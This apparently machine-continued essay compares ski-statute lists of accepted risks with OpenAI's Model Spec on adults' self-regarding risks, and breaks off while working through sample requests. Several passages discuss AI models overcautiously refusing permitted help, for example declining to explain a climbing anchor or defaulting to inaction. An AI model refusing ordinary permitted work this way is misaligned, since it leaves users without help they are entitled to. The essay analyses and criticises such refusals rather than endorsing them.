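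Drafting a law takes work once, but applying it takes work in every case. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that come up often and in similar form. Writing a rule for a situation that is rare or differs each time may be wasted effort.

Let D be the cost of drafting and A the cost of applying the law in one dispute. A list is cheaper overall once the number of disputes exceeds

(D for the list − D for the definition) ÷ (A for the definition − A for the list).

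To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a list costs $400,000 to research and draft, and a general definition costs $50,000. Each dispute costs $20,000 under the list and $55,000 under the definition. The list costs $350,000 more to produce but saves $35,000 per dispute, so it breaks even after ten disputes.

| Number of disputes | Total cost with a list | Total cost with a general definition |
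|---|---|---|
| 4 | $480,000 | $270,000 |
| 10 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 100 | $2,400,000 | $5,550,000 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that disputes are cheaper under a list. If a court requires evidence about whether each listed risk was integral to the sport, as Utah's did, the cost per dispute might rise to $50,000, and the list would then need seventy disputes to recover its cost. The calculation also leaves out mistakes. Saving money on a dispute is not worthwhile if the list bars a claim that the legislature would have wanted to allow.

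Kaplow's reasoning explains why a general definition suits Wyoming's act. The act covers activities from soccer to backcountry trips, and a separate list of dangers for each would take years to write and mostly go unused. Skiing is a better candidate for a list because many people ski and they keep encountering the same dangers.

Wyoming's legislators eventually treated skiing that way. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Ski Safety Act* (2017) describes a law that took ski areas out of the general act, gave them their own definition of inherent risk, and required them to post signs, mark hazards and maintain lifts. The definition in the bill as introduced, the Wyoming Legislature's *Ski Safety Act* (2017), covers dangers that are "part of the sport of skiing, including" a list that begins with changing weather, much like Colorado's. The general definition still applies to other activities,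 according to the 2026 text of the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Statutes*.

A standard can also become easier to apply over time. Kaplow noted that once a court applies a standard in a decision that binds later courts, that part of the standard works like a rule. This happened in Pennsylvania, where *Hughes* settled whether collisions at the base of a slope are an accepted risk. It happens more slowly in Wyoming because juries decide so many of the questions.

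### Evidence about lawsuits, premiums and injuries

There is little evidence on whether lists have changed the number of lawsuits or injuries, or the price of insurance. Recreation Law claims that Pennsylvania's lack of a list leads to more litigation, because every plaintiff can argue that the risk was not inherent. That is plausible but not backed by a count of lawsuits, and skiers in states with lists have made much the same argument about avalanches and timing shacks.

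Blum, writing in 2001, could not find figures on claims or premiums from before and after North Carolina's act. She found an estimate of 339,462 horse-riding injuries in the United States between 1992 and 1996, but a national total can't show whether riders were hurt more or less often in states with a particular kind of statute.

More recent complaints about insurance mostly don't concern lists. In 2025 a spokeswoman for the National Ski Areas Association told PropertyCasualty360 that an insurer had left Oregon because of a court decision against releases. Even if she was right about the insurer's reasons, her account isn't evidence about the effect of a list. Feldman and Stein found that operators did better in court in California, which has no ski statute, than in Vermont or Colorado. That finding is more relevant, but the three states differ in many other ways, and Vermont's statute has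 no list.

Counting appeals would not measure predictability either. A state may have few appeals because everyone understands the law, or because both sides find it so unpredictable that they settle. A state with many skiers or very large damages may also have more appeals even if its statute is clear.

A better study would use insurers' files, including settlements, and compare claims per skier visit before and after a state adopted a list. Wyoming's 2017 change looks like an opportunity, but the legislature introduced new operator duties at the same time, so a fall in claims might be due to better signs. Idaho and Montana, the obvious neighbours for comparison, had changed their own lists only two or three years earlier.

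## How AI specifications treat risks adults take on themselves

A ski statute determines who bears the loss after an accident, while an AI specification applies earlier, when an adult asks a model for help with something that might hurt her. A self-regarding risk is one that falls mainly on the person who chooses to take it, such as using a chainsaw alone, fasting for a week or putting one's savings into a single company.

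OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the specification for the models behind ChatGPT, lists requests that the model should refuse or handle with care, but it has no counterpart to Colorado's seven categories of accepted danger. OpenAI calls this list of requests "currently comprehensive". Anything else is permitted in principle, because the model should never refuse unless the document or another valid instruction requires it.

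If OpenAI forgets to include a danger in this list, the user therefore gets her answer, whereas a skier injured by a danger that Colorado's legislators left out of the ski statute may have a claim against the resort.

That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The first, in December 2025, added principles for users under 18. The second, in August 2026, dealt with teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in users' questions, and some smaller matters. Neither summary mentions a change in how the assistant should treat adults who want to do something dangerous.

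### Freedom for the user and harm to the user

OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool and aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". The assistant may push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. On its own, this rule would come close to defining an accepted risk as any risk an adult chooses to take after hearing the objection.

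But OpenAI also aims to prevent its models from causing serious harm "to users or others". When it announced an earlier version of its specification, OpenAI similarly allowed discussion of any idea, provided that the model did no significant harm to the user or anyone else. Both statements cover harm to the user, and neither makes an exception for risks the user has agreed to take.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that these opening goals should help resolve ambiguities in the rest of the Spec. They help very little with risks users take on themselves, because one goal favours the user's choice and another favours her safety. Utah's judges had the same trouble with the state's ski act, whose statement of purpose supported both the majority and the dissent in *Rutherford*.

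### Who can change which rule

OpenAI gives every instruction in the document one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a *root* instruction during a conversation. OpenAI can vary a *system* instruction, for instance by the user's age, but developers and users can't. A developer, meaning a business that deploys the model in its own product, can override a *developer* default. Developers and users can both override a *user* default, but only explicitly. They can override a *guideline* implicitly. For example, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing.

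The company's 2026 account calls the root and system instructions "hard rules" and the overridable ones "defaults." Of the provisions that bear most directly on risks adults take on themselves, some are hard rules and others are defaults.

| Subject | Level | Who can override it | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps for harmful activities | Root | Nobody | What counts as detailed, and as harm to people |
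| Advice that could cause immediate injury | Root | Nobody | How great the risk is and how much skill it demands |
| Illicit behaviour | Root | Nobody | Whether the user has shown an illicit purpose |
| Self-harm, delusions and mania | Root | Nobody | Whether the context suggests a real danger |
| Erotica and gore | System | OpenAI | Whether an artistic, scientific or similar context makes it appropriate |
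| Legal, medical and financial advice | Developer | OpenAI or the developer | Where information becomes definitive advice |
| Insults | User | OpenAI, the developer or the user | Whether an insult is gratuitous |

OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic, but it has put the provisions about physical danger at the highest level of authority.

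A root instruction can still be vague, because its level only determines who may change it. The root instruction about immediate injury leaves nearly everything to the assistant's judgment, so in legal terms it is a standard that nobody may waive.

### A chainsaw and a kitchen knife

OpenAI explains the provision on immediate injury mainly through examples. In one, a user on a video call gestures to a chainsaw and asks how to use it. In the approved reply, the assistant assumes she is new to the tool, because the two have not discussed chainsaws before, and recommends professional guidance. Telling her to pick it up and start cutting is a violation.

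In another example, a user chopping vegetables with a loose grip asks whether he is doing it correctly. The assistant should tell him about the grip and suggest a video on knife handling. If it only recommends professional guidance, in exactly the same words OpenAI approved for the chainsaw, OpenAI counts that as a violation too, because it is unhelpful.

The cases differ in how much risk there is and how much skill the user needs to manage it. This test is sensible and easy to apply to a chainsaw or a vegetable knife, but much harder to apply to a table saw or a first night of camping alone in winter, where it isn't obvious whether holding back or explaining would be the worse mistake.

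The approved chainsaw answer is also rather unhelpful. Someone who has already bought the saw will probably use it whether or not she finds an instructor, and a few sentences about protective clothing would help her more than advice to consult a professional. The provision allows the assistant to suggest safety precautions and generic good practice, but OpenAI's example doesn't do so.

The horse-riding statutes deal with a similar problem through the matching exception. In the chainsaw example, the assistant assumes the user is a novice without trying to find out what she can manage. But it does so only because the subject hasn't come up before, which implies that a user who had described ten years of felling trees should get a different answer.

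Accepting the danger would probably not have the same effect. Under the Model Spec, a user's message cannot change how the assistant interprets a higher-level instruction, and the assistant should generally decline to argue about it. A user who writes "I accept all the risks" is trying to waive a root instruction, and this fails for much the same reason that the release in *Miller v. Crested Butte* failed against the lift rules. If she instead writes "I have done this for ten years", she is offering evidence of her skill, which the assistant has to consider anyway. The assistant can't verify her claim, just as a stable can't when it relies on a rider's own account.

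One small example from OpenAI does treat a specific risk as the user's own business. If a user on video walks away from a pan on a lit stove, the assistant should say nothing, and OpenAI marks a warning at that point as a violation. Once black smoke starts coming from the pan, the danger is imminent and the assistant should speak up.

### Instructions that "could harm people"

A root instruction forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, "could harm people or property", or could lead to large-scale harm. A climber might ask how to build an anchor for abseiling, which is lawful but could kill her. If "people" includes the person asking, the assistant has to withhold the steps, and for the same reason it couldn't teach anyone to ski.

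The canons that courts applied to the ski lists can also be applied to this sentence. Under *noscitur a sociis*, the instruction is about helping someone to hurt others, because the neighbouring words concern crime and large-scale harm, and OpenAI next mentions chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But OpenAI counts harm to users elsewhere in the same document. It also puts these instructions in a category of restricted content that the assistant may not produce even for informational or historical purposes, except in tasks such as translating text that the user supplied.

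Under a later, more useful sentence, the assistant should leave out step-by-step instructions "that could amplify the risk of harm" when information has both legitimate and harmful uses. Careful instructions for an anchor *reduce* the climber's risk, because she is much more likely to die from an anchor she improvises. So the better reading is that the assistant may answer, perhaps while urging her to practise with someone experienced. But the text does not require that reading, and a cautious model could plausibly refuse.

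### Lawful and unlawful risks

The document is clearer about risks that involve breaking the law. OpenAI lets the assistant give a general account of methamphetamine and its dangers, but not a recipe with quantities, temperatures or durations, whatever the user's reason for asking. If a user reveals an illicit purpose, the assistant should refuse to provide even information it would otherwise give, because OpenAI considers such help an implicit endorsement of the act. If the purpose is unclear, the assistant should usually assume the best, and it should never question the user to decide whether to refuse.

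This provision does not distinguish illicit acts that endanger others from those that mainly endanger the user. Skiing a closed trail is a civil infraction in Colorado, so a skier who asks for the easiest way onto one has revealed an illicit purpose, even though she is the person most likely to be hurt. She would not reveal such a purpose by asking about an equally steep open trail.

The distinction between guidance and neutral information matters more with drugs. Suppose a man tells the assistant he will take an illegal drug tonight and asks what not to mix it with. A plan for taking the drug would be guidance for illicit behaviour, but a warning about a dangerous combination could count as neutral information about consequences, which the assistant may give. OpenAI has also committed to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", so the assistant should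 probably give the warning.

A cautious model might still find a reason not to answer. When two root-level principles conflict, the default is inaction, which in a conversation usually means giving no answer. That default is safe when someone asks about weapons, but it is a poor one when a man will take a drug whether or not the model answers him.

### Self-harm and doubtful choices

A skier accepts the risk of hitting a tree without wanting to hit it, whereas someone who self-harms intends the injury. A root-level rule in OpenAI's specification forbids the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm, and a user can't change this rule by insisting that the choice is theirs. The assistant should tell the user that they are not alone and that people can help, and should advise them to seek help immediately if they are in imminent danger.

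Danger is harder to recognise when the user doesn't mention it. Asking where to buy a rope is routine for a climber, but in one example the user also writes that he has lost his job and can't pay his rent. The assistant should respond to the possibility that he is considering suicide and not direct him to a shop.

In an example about mania, a user has not slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths, and wants the cheapest flights to Iceland for the next day. The approved reply offers no flights and encourages the user to rest and discuss the plan with a professional or someone they trust. Flying to Iceland is lawful and not especially dangerous, so the concern must be whether the user is in a fit state to choose.

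The ski statutes contain no such inquiry, and they hold a first-time skier to the same accepted risks as an expert. OpenAI's approach is kinder, but it relies on the assistant to make a diagnosis from a few sentences. The assistant will sometimes mistake a traveller's excitement for mania. That does little harm, since he can buy the ticket on any travel site, but mistaking mania for excitement could do much more.

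### Insults and investments

OpenAI lets users accept some risks to themselves. The rule that the assistant should not abuse people is a user-level default, which means a user can switch it off for himself. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the assistant to roast him. The assistant responds with a joke about his hairline, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

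This is the document's clearest case of a person changing what the assistant may do by accepting a harm. The stakes are low. The professor can invite mockery of his hair, but his consent wouldn't permit slurs about his race, because a separate root instruction forbids slurs and other demeaning language aimed at protected groups.

OpenAI treats financial risks differently. A user who asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme is considering a risk to her own savings. The assistant should point out that broad index funds suit most people's goals better than single stocks, suggest a licensed professional, and offer to set out the cases for and against Acme, but it should not tell her to buy or sell. A bare statement that it isn't a financial adviser is a violation, so here too OpenAI rejects caution that gives the user nothing useful.

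This default is set at the developer level, so a business that builds an investment app on the model can override it, but the user whose savings are at stake can't. That is odd, though there may be a good reason for it, since giving regulated advice can create legal duties for the business that offers it. Even so, the user can't have the assistant drop its caution about her own money, although she can accept jokes at her own expense.

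### Erotica and the adult mode

OpenAI also says the assistant should generally not produce erotica or extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, artistic and similar contexts. If a user asks for a story about two people having sex on a train, the assistant should write a suggestive version without explicit detail. OpenAI puts sexual content involving minors in a separate category, which the assistant must never produce.

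After OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode". By October 2025 the company was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, both in ChatGPT and for developers, while keeping a firm ban on sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The system level suits such a plan because OpenAI could allow this material for adults without changing any root instruction.

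No such permission appears in the summaries OpenAI published with the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026. Both summaries concentrate on teenagers. But the work on teenagers did produce a way to separate adults from minors, which an adult mode would need.

### Teenagers, and adults who might be teenagers

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, after the American Psychological Association had reviewed an early draft. The first commitment is to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals when they conflict. The higher-risk areas include self-harm, sexualised roleplay, graphic content, disordered eating, requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, and "dangerous activities and substances". According to the release notes, the assistant should refuse to take part in dangerous activities or substance misuse, offer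 safer alternatives, and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

This is the closest the Model Spec comes to a list of risks people take on themselves, but it lists risks the assistant should *not* help a teenager take. It is also very broad. A sixteen-year-old ski racer who asks how to take a gate faster is asking about a dangerous activity in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to believe that OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse. The assistant therefore has to read "dangerous" as something like "unreasonably dangerous for someone of that age", much as the Utah Supreme Court had to limit the meaning of "rocks".

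OpenAI uses age to determine which set of rules applies before the assistant considers the activity. Age mostly matters much less under the recreation statutes. Wyoming's general act covers participants of any age. Colorado's court applied the ordinary ski act to a claim over a thirteen-year-old's death, and Utah's did the same for a ten-year-old's brain injury.

That makes errors about age important. In December 2025 OpenAI was beginning to introduce a model that predicts users' ages. If OpenAI is not confident about a user's age, it gives them the under-18 experience, and adults can then verify their age. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced a separate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

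If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, she loses some freedom until she proves her age. Treating a teenager as an adult is harder to correct, because a teenager who wants the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. This is a fair argument for the cautious default, but an adult who would rather not prove her age may have to accept a teenager's rules about dangerous activities.

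### Why OpenAI mixes rules with judgment

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI explains why it uses several kinds of guidance. It tries to have few hard rules, and to adopt those that could limit intellectual freedom only when they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. Defaults let people predict what the assistant will do without writing their own instructions each time. For grey areas, the company lists considerations for the assistant to weigh, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule", and adds borderline examples.

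The examples work rather like decided court cases. Someone who wants to know how the assistant should handle a table saw can ask whether it is more like the chainsaw or the kitchen knife. OpenAI compares its document with a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to fill the gaps. But courts keep adding decisions and giving reasons for them, while OpenAI deliberately keeps its examples few and often explains them in only a few words.

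OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs more than a short instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. If the instruction were that short, people outside the model couldn't debate which requests it should refuse. This reasoning is persuasive in the chainsaw case, because a more capable model would know more about chainsaws, but that knowledge wouldn't determine how far it should defer to an adult who wants to use one unsafely.

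The company's other main reason is that the assistant has only the conversation to work from, which rarely shows the user's full situation, her intentions, or what other safeguards exist. Written guidance can replace many separate judgments and make responses to similar requests more consistent. This resembles Kaplow's argument for writing rules for common situations.

OpenAI does not expect rules to be enough in the long run. It writes that as AI systems act more independently, trust in them will depend more on broader dispositions, including the ability to reason well about human values in context.

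### Testing whether models follow the document

The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. The company usually writes the text to describe how it wants its models to behave zero to three months later. Training may lag behind a revision, or may teach a model the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. The chainsaw example is therefore only weak evidence of what ChatGPT would tell a real user in the same situation.

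OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios, with the March account. It tried to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of representative examples, partly to find out whether models interpret the text as its writers meant it. OpenAI compared successive models section by section and concluded that their alignment had improved broadly. It added that the results also reflect, to a small extent, that older models were measured against newer policies.

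A compliance rate for a whole section of a specification can hide the mistakes that matter most for risky activities. Suppose a section has twenty scenarios about such activities and two models each fail two of them. One model refuses to correct a cook's grip on his knife, which is a nuisance, and the other tells novices to start cutting with a chainsaw, which could cause a serious injury. Both models score 90 per cent, because OpenAI counts excessive caution as a violation as well as excessive help.

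A few examples also show little about how a model interprets an ambiguous passage. A model might handle requests about a chainsaw and a knife correctly and still refuse to explain a climbing anchor. To find such gaps, a tester would need to try many borderline requests of the same kind, varying the user's stated experience slightly, and check whether different models and human readers agreed on the right answer.

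Nor can a suite built from the Model Spec's own assertions test a list of accepted risks, because the document doesn't contain one.

The newer tests for teenagers have a similar limit. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had added under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. It listed the areas tested as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content. It did not list dangerous activities, although ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to protect against them.

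## Should an AI specification list the risks an adult accepts?

A company could add to its specification a list of the dangers an adult may choose to face. The list would name activities such as climbing or fasting and instruct the model to help adults with them even though they might get hurt. None of the works cited below argues for such a list, but one can build an argument from the reasons legislators gave for theirs and the reasons OpenAI gives for writing rules at all:

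1. Users can rely on what the company has settled in advance.
2. A list makes it more likely that people who ask for the same thing get the same answer.
3. A list stops the company from replacing the user's view of which risks are worthwhile with its own.
4. So many people ask about the same dangerous activities that careful drafting repays its cost.

The alternative is to give the model a general principle, such as respect for an adult's informed choice, and leave each request to its judgment.

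### What users can rely on

A woman planning a week of climbing with a model's help would want to know at the start that it won't refuse on the fourth day, when she asks how to get down. A business building a climbing app on the model has even more reason to want this assurance, because it has to decide before it spends the money. OpenAI similarly says that publishing rules helps people tell whether a surprising answer is "a bug or a feature" and means the company has to make any changes explicit. If the list includes climbing and the model won't discuss it, the user can at least show that the refusal is a mistake.

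A user can't rely on the list for activities that nobody thought to name. Colorado's courts took years to decide whether "snow conditions" included an avalanche, and users would raise questions like that every day. A list could also lead a model to refuse people it now helps. The Model Spec currently permits whatever it doesn't restrict, but if OpenAI added a list that named climbing and not caving, a model might treat the omission as deliberate and refuse to help a caver. OpenAI can prevent this by stating that omissions imply nothing, but the caver would then have to rely on the general definition, just as she would without a list.

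Adding entries to a list of accepted risks helps only up to a point. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, retells the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but somebody has to decide about bicycles, roller skates, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack, and a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Each definition or exception that settles one of these cases adds words that need defining. Hart thought that a word has a settled core of meaning and a disputed fringe, and that decided cases gradually clarify the fringe.

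A company could imitate this by publishing decided cases along with its list. Caputo proposes something similar for public consultations on AI values. When people choose a principle, a language model generates examples of how it might apply, and they mark the ones that match what they meant. He warns that a model may mostly produce examples near the ordinary meaning of a word. For "climbing", it would then produce many examples of rock climbers and perhaps none of someone sixty feet up a tree with a saw, which is the sort of case where a user needs a ruling.

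### The same question, different answers

It is unfair if two experienced climbers ask an AI the same question and only one gets an answer. Written rules alone don't prevent this. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution, or written principles, that Anthropic published for its Claude models. They asked five openly available models whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The five rules with the most disagreement included one to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", and a company that didn't want to list accepted risks might write a similar rule for dangerous activities.

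The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of models that gave each verdict. Entropy is zero when all five models agree. With two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, it is 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split. The researchers then told the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, using twelve methods adapted from legal theory and the canons of construction. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models had no such instructions.

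A list would therefore probably need instructions on how to read it. The models also tended to read broadly unless told otherwise. Broad readings would apply a list of accepted risks to more activities, but they would also widen the exceptions, so users might not get more help.

A longer document won't necessarily help either. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports how three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, which is long and full of examples. One model flagged 48.1 per cent of the responses as problematic, while the other two flagged about 36 per cent. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case they disagreed about whether an educational answer on finance needed a disclaimer. The researchers were trying to stress-test the document, so models probably agree more often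 about everyday requests.

Neither study tested a list of named activities. Models would presumably agree that ice climbing counts as climbing, but a list would do much less to help them agree on whether a user sounds desperate.

Two people who should get different answers can also type the same request. One may be a guide with twenty winters of experience and the other a fifteen-year-old. A stable matching a rider to a horse can at least watch the rider get on, but a model has only the user's account.

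How much this matters depends partly on how many people a refusal would deter from climbing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people tell a model they are experienced winter climbers, and 10,000 of them are exaggerating. Without advice, one in 1,000 of the experienced climbers and one in 100 of the exaggerators would die on the mountain. Good advice cuts both death rates by a fifth, and a refusal deters only some of the exaggerators.

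| Exaggerators who stay at home if the model refuses | Deaths if it refuses | Deaths if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 170 | 152 |
| 4,000 | 150 | 152 |

On these figures, answering everyone saves lives unless a refusal would deter nearly four in ten of the people who exaggerate their skill. A refusal probably does little to stop an adult who has already packed, but it may well stop a teenager who was only half serious. That is a reason to treat doubts about age more strictly than doubts about skill. The calculation includes only deaths, not what the climb is worth to the people who make it.

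### Whose view of the risk

If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the assistant to write it without first insisting on an ethical justification, which it counts as a violation. OpenAI explains that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality" on a very broad scale. The same reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a fast or a climb, because a tobacco company's products harm its customers, while a climber mostly endangers herself. OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion, and its rules on physical danger are among those that no user can override.

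A list of accepted risks still reflects the company's values, because someone at the company has to choose the entries. If the list includes climbing but leaves out bare-knuckle boxing, the company has judged climbing the more acceptable risk. But a list makes that decision public, so people outside the company can object to it. When a company leaves the matter to the model's judgment, its preferences still influence the answers through training, but nobody outside the company can read them.

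Respect for a person's choice also assumes the person is able to choose. Someone who is drunk, psychotic or under pressure from a partner may type the same sentence as anyone else. A driver also can't accept the risk of a crash on behalf of his passenger. The list therefore needs exceptions for impaired consent and for danger to other people. These exceptions have to be standards, since nobody can list every form that despair takes. Blum complained that North Carolina's negligence exception swallowed the immunity for horse businesses. An exception for "signs of distress" could do the same if a model treated every mention of a bad week as distress.

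Even with exceptions, a list leaves the model less to assess. If the list includes climbing frozen waterfalls, the model has to assess whether this person can make that choice and whether anyone else will suffer for it, but not whether the hobby is sensible.

### Writing for millions of users

OpenAI says its models interact with hundreds of millions of users. Kaplow's reasoning about rules suggests that subjects many people ask about in similar words are good candidates for rules drafted in advance. This supports including entries for climbing and fasting, but not for stunts that few people ask about.

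A model can also help badly with a listed activity. OpenAI's examples of mistakes in execution include incorrect medication dosages. A climber who accepts the risk of an avalanche hasn't accepted the risk that the model will tell her to take a rope too short for the descent. In *Clover*, the Utah court similarly distinguished dangers that skiers want to face from hazards that reasonable care would remove. If training on a list taught a model that listed activities need no further thought, more people would get help, but the help would be worse. The company can guard against this by writing a duty of accuracy into the same provision.

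A mistake in the list would reach everyone who asked, but letting the model judge each case would not avoid this problem. Judges who hear cases one at a time make scattered mistakes, which other judges can correct on appeal. A model's users all rely on the same model. If it tends to play down the danger of cold water, it may do so in thousands of conversations, and no written sentence will reveal the tendency.

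People can find some errors in a list just by reading it. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes VeriSpec, apparently the first method for auditing the text of a specification directly rather than the behaviour that results from it. Such an audit might find two entries that contradict each other, but it would be less likely to reveal an activity that everyone had forgotten to list.

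### Where the analogy breaks down

A court applies a ski statute after it knows how the accident happened, but an AI model has to respond before the outing, to someone who may have a good day or may die.

The statutes affect conduct in advance through the duties they give operators. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* contrasts law as an umpire, which identifies badly aligned AI systems, with law as a coach, which supplies solutions to copy. The operators' duties would be easy to copy because they already specify what someone must do, but the immunity clause is harder because it only affects how a lawsuit is decided.

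The difference in timing weakens the case for a list. A statutory list can spare the parties a trial because a claim either falls within the immunity or doesn't. A model has no trial to avoid, and it can answer part of a question, ask one of its own, or give the route with a warning, so it has less need for a sharp line between the risks the user has accepted and those she hasn't.

A model's errors are also harder to discover than a court's. A court that misreads a list usually leaves an opinion that lawyers can criticise and a higher court can reverse. If a model wrongly refuses to help a climber, she looks elsewhere, and the company may never learn of the error.

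An entry in a specification also wouldn't stop an injured user from suing. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules and use legal methods. They stress that this work is not mainly about who pays for harm and can't replace the law that decides it. Saying in a specification that a user "accepts" a risk can therefore only mean that the model will help her, not that she has given up a legal claim if the help is bad.

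AI specifications also differ from ski statutes in who writes them. Kolt and colleagues base their case for using law largely on its legitimacy. In a democracy, legislators answer to voters, debate in public and give reasons, whereas companies write specifications with little public input or scrutiny. If they are right, a company that copies the form of a ski statute gains none of the statute's authority.

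The contrast between ski acts and company specifications is slightly less sharp than that, because the operators' trade body drafted the model ski act, while OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Model Spec and reports that public feedback has led to many revisions. But employees are not an electorate, and the company says one of its goals is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. A company's list of accepted risks resembles the release on a lift ticket more than the statute, in that one party writes it and the other can only accept or refuse it. Courts can refuse to enforce a release, but a user who dislikes a specification can send feedback or switch to a competitor. Competition is probably a better check on lists that are too cautious than on reckless ones, since a permissive model may attract customers.

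A company could make its list easier to interpret by publishing its drafting history. He et al. point out that the constitutions used to train AI models have no equivalent of legislative history. In the Colorado avalanche case, the dissent could cite a sponsor's explanation of why legislators had struck out "but not limited to". A short published note on why the company left boxing off its list would serve the same purpose and take little effort to write.

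Other areas of law suggest different models for an AI assistant. In their survey, Kolt and colleagues mention proposals to give AI systems a fiduciary duty of loyalty that would require them to act strictly in their users' best interests. A model with that duty might try hard to talk the climber out of going, while one that followed the ski statutes would let her accept the risk. They also note that the law sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification before acting on someone's behalf, and a list of accepted risks could include that duty.

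The nearest AI counterpart to statutory immunity is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced on 12 June 2025. Like Utah's and Colorado's legislators, she blamed unclear liability for holding back a useful industry. The bill would protect developers from civil liability for their products' errors, but only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. A developer would have to publish its model specification and a model card (a technical description of the product) and tell professionals about known failures. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and missing that deadline would remove immunity only for harm caused by the delay. Recklessness and wilful misconduct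 would not be protected. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the senator's office, says professionals would still have to verify the output and stand behind their advice. The bill lists no accepted risks and would not apply to a climber who asks on her own behalf. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still showed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee and recorded no activity there. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

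Other proposals would make developers easier to sue. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would impose a duty of care on developers and bar enforcement of contract terms that waive a user's rights. Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) reports that a House Democrat put forward a draft with a similar aim on 7 October 2026. Under Blackburn's draft, a company probably couldn't use a list of accepted risks in its terms of service to defeat a claim, though it could still use the list to guide its model.

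### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's own, written to test the idea. It is not any company's policy.

1. *Definition.* An accepted personal risk is a danger of a lawful activity that falls mainly on the adult who has chosen to do it. It does not include any danger that the assistant adds through careless or inaccurate help.
2. *List.* Accepted personal risks include, but are not limited to, the dangers of climbing, skiing, horse riding, sailing, swimming in open water, endurance exercise, fasting and using power tools. The absence of an activity from this list implies nothing about it.
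3. *Effect.* The assistant must not refuse to help, or hold back useful detail, only because an accepted personal risk is serious.
4. *Exceptions.* Paragraph 3 does not apply if the assistant has good reason to think that the user is a minor, wants to come to harm, or is in no state to make the choice, or that the plan seriously endangers someone who has not knowingly agreed to it.
5. *Remaining duties.* The assistant must give accurate help, mention the gravest dangers briefly, ask about experience or health when the answer would change its advice, and reconsider if the user reveals something new. The user cannot waive these duties.

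The last sentence follows *Miller*, which held that a release could not remove a chairlift operator's statutory duties. In OpenAI's system, the clause would need root authority and would have to state that it overrides the other root rules within its scope. Otherwise the rules on physical danger, or the default of inaction, would override it.

### Five requests

A woman asks for help planning a solo climb of a snow gully in January. Climbing is on the list of accepted risks, so the assistant can't refuse on the grounds that going alone is dangerous. It asks what she has climbed before, then gives her the detail she needs on equipment, timing and the way down, and tells her to check the avalanche forecast and leave her plans with somebody. If she has never worn crampons, it should tell her the gully is a bad place to start and suggest an easier route, but it can still answer her questions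 about the gully.

A model using its own judgment might respond the same way, or it might only recommend a guide, much as OpenAI's approved answer about the chainsaw does. The list makes more difference to this request than to the other four. Rescuers might have to go out after her, but they take on that work knowing it is dangerous, so the exception for other people doesn't apply.

A man might want to fast for ten days on water alone. Fasting is also on the list, but the entry helps him less. A fast that is merely unpleasant for one person may quickly become dangerous for someone who takes insulin, and going straight back to normal meals after a long fast can also be dangerous, so the assistant has to ask about his health and medicines. If he says he is already very thin and terrified of gaining weight, he may be in no state to make the choice, and the exception would apply.

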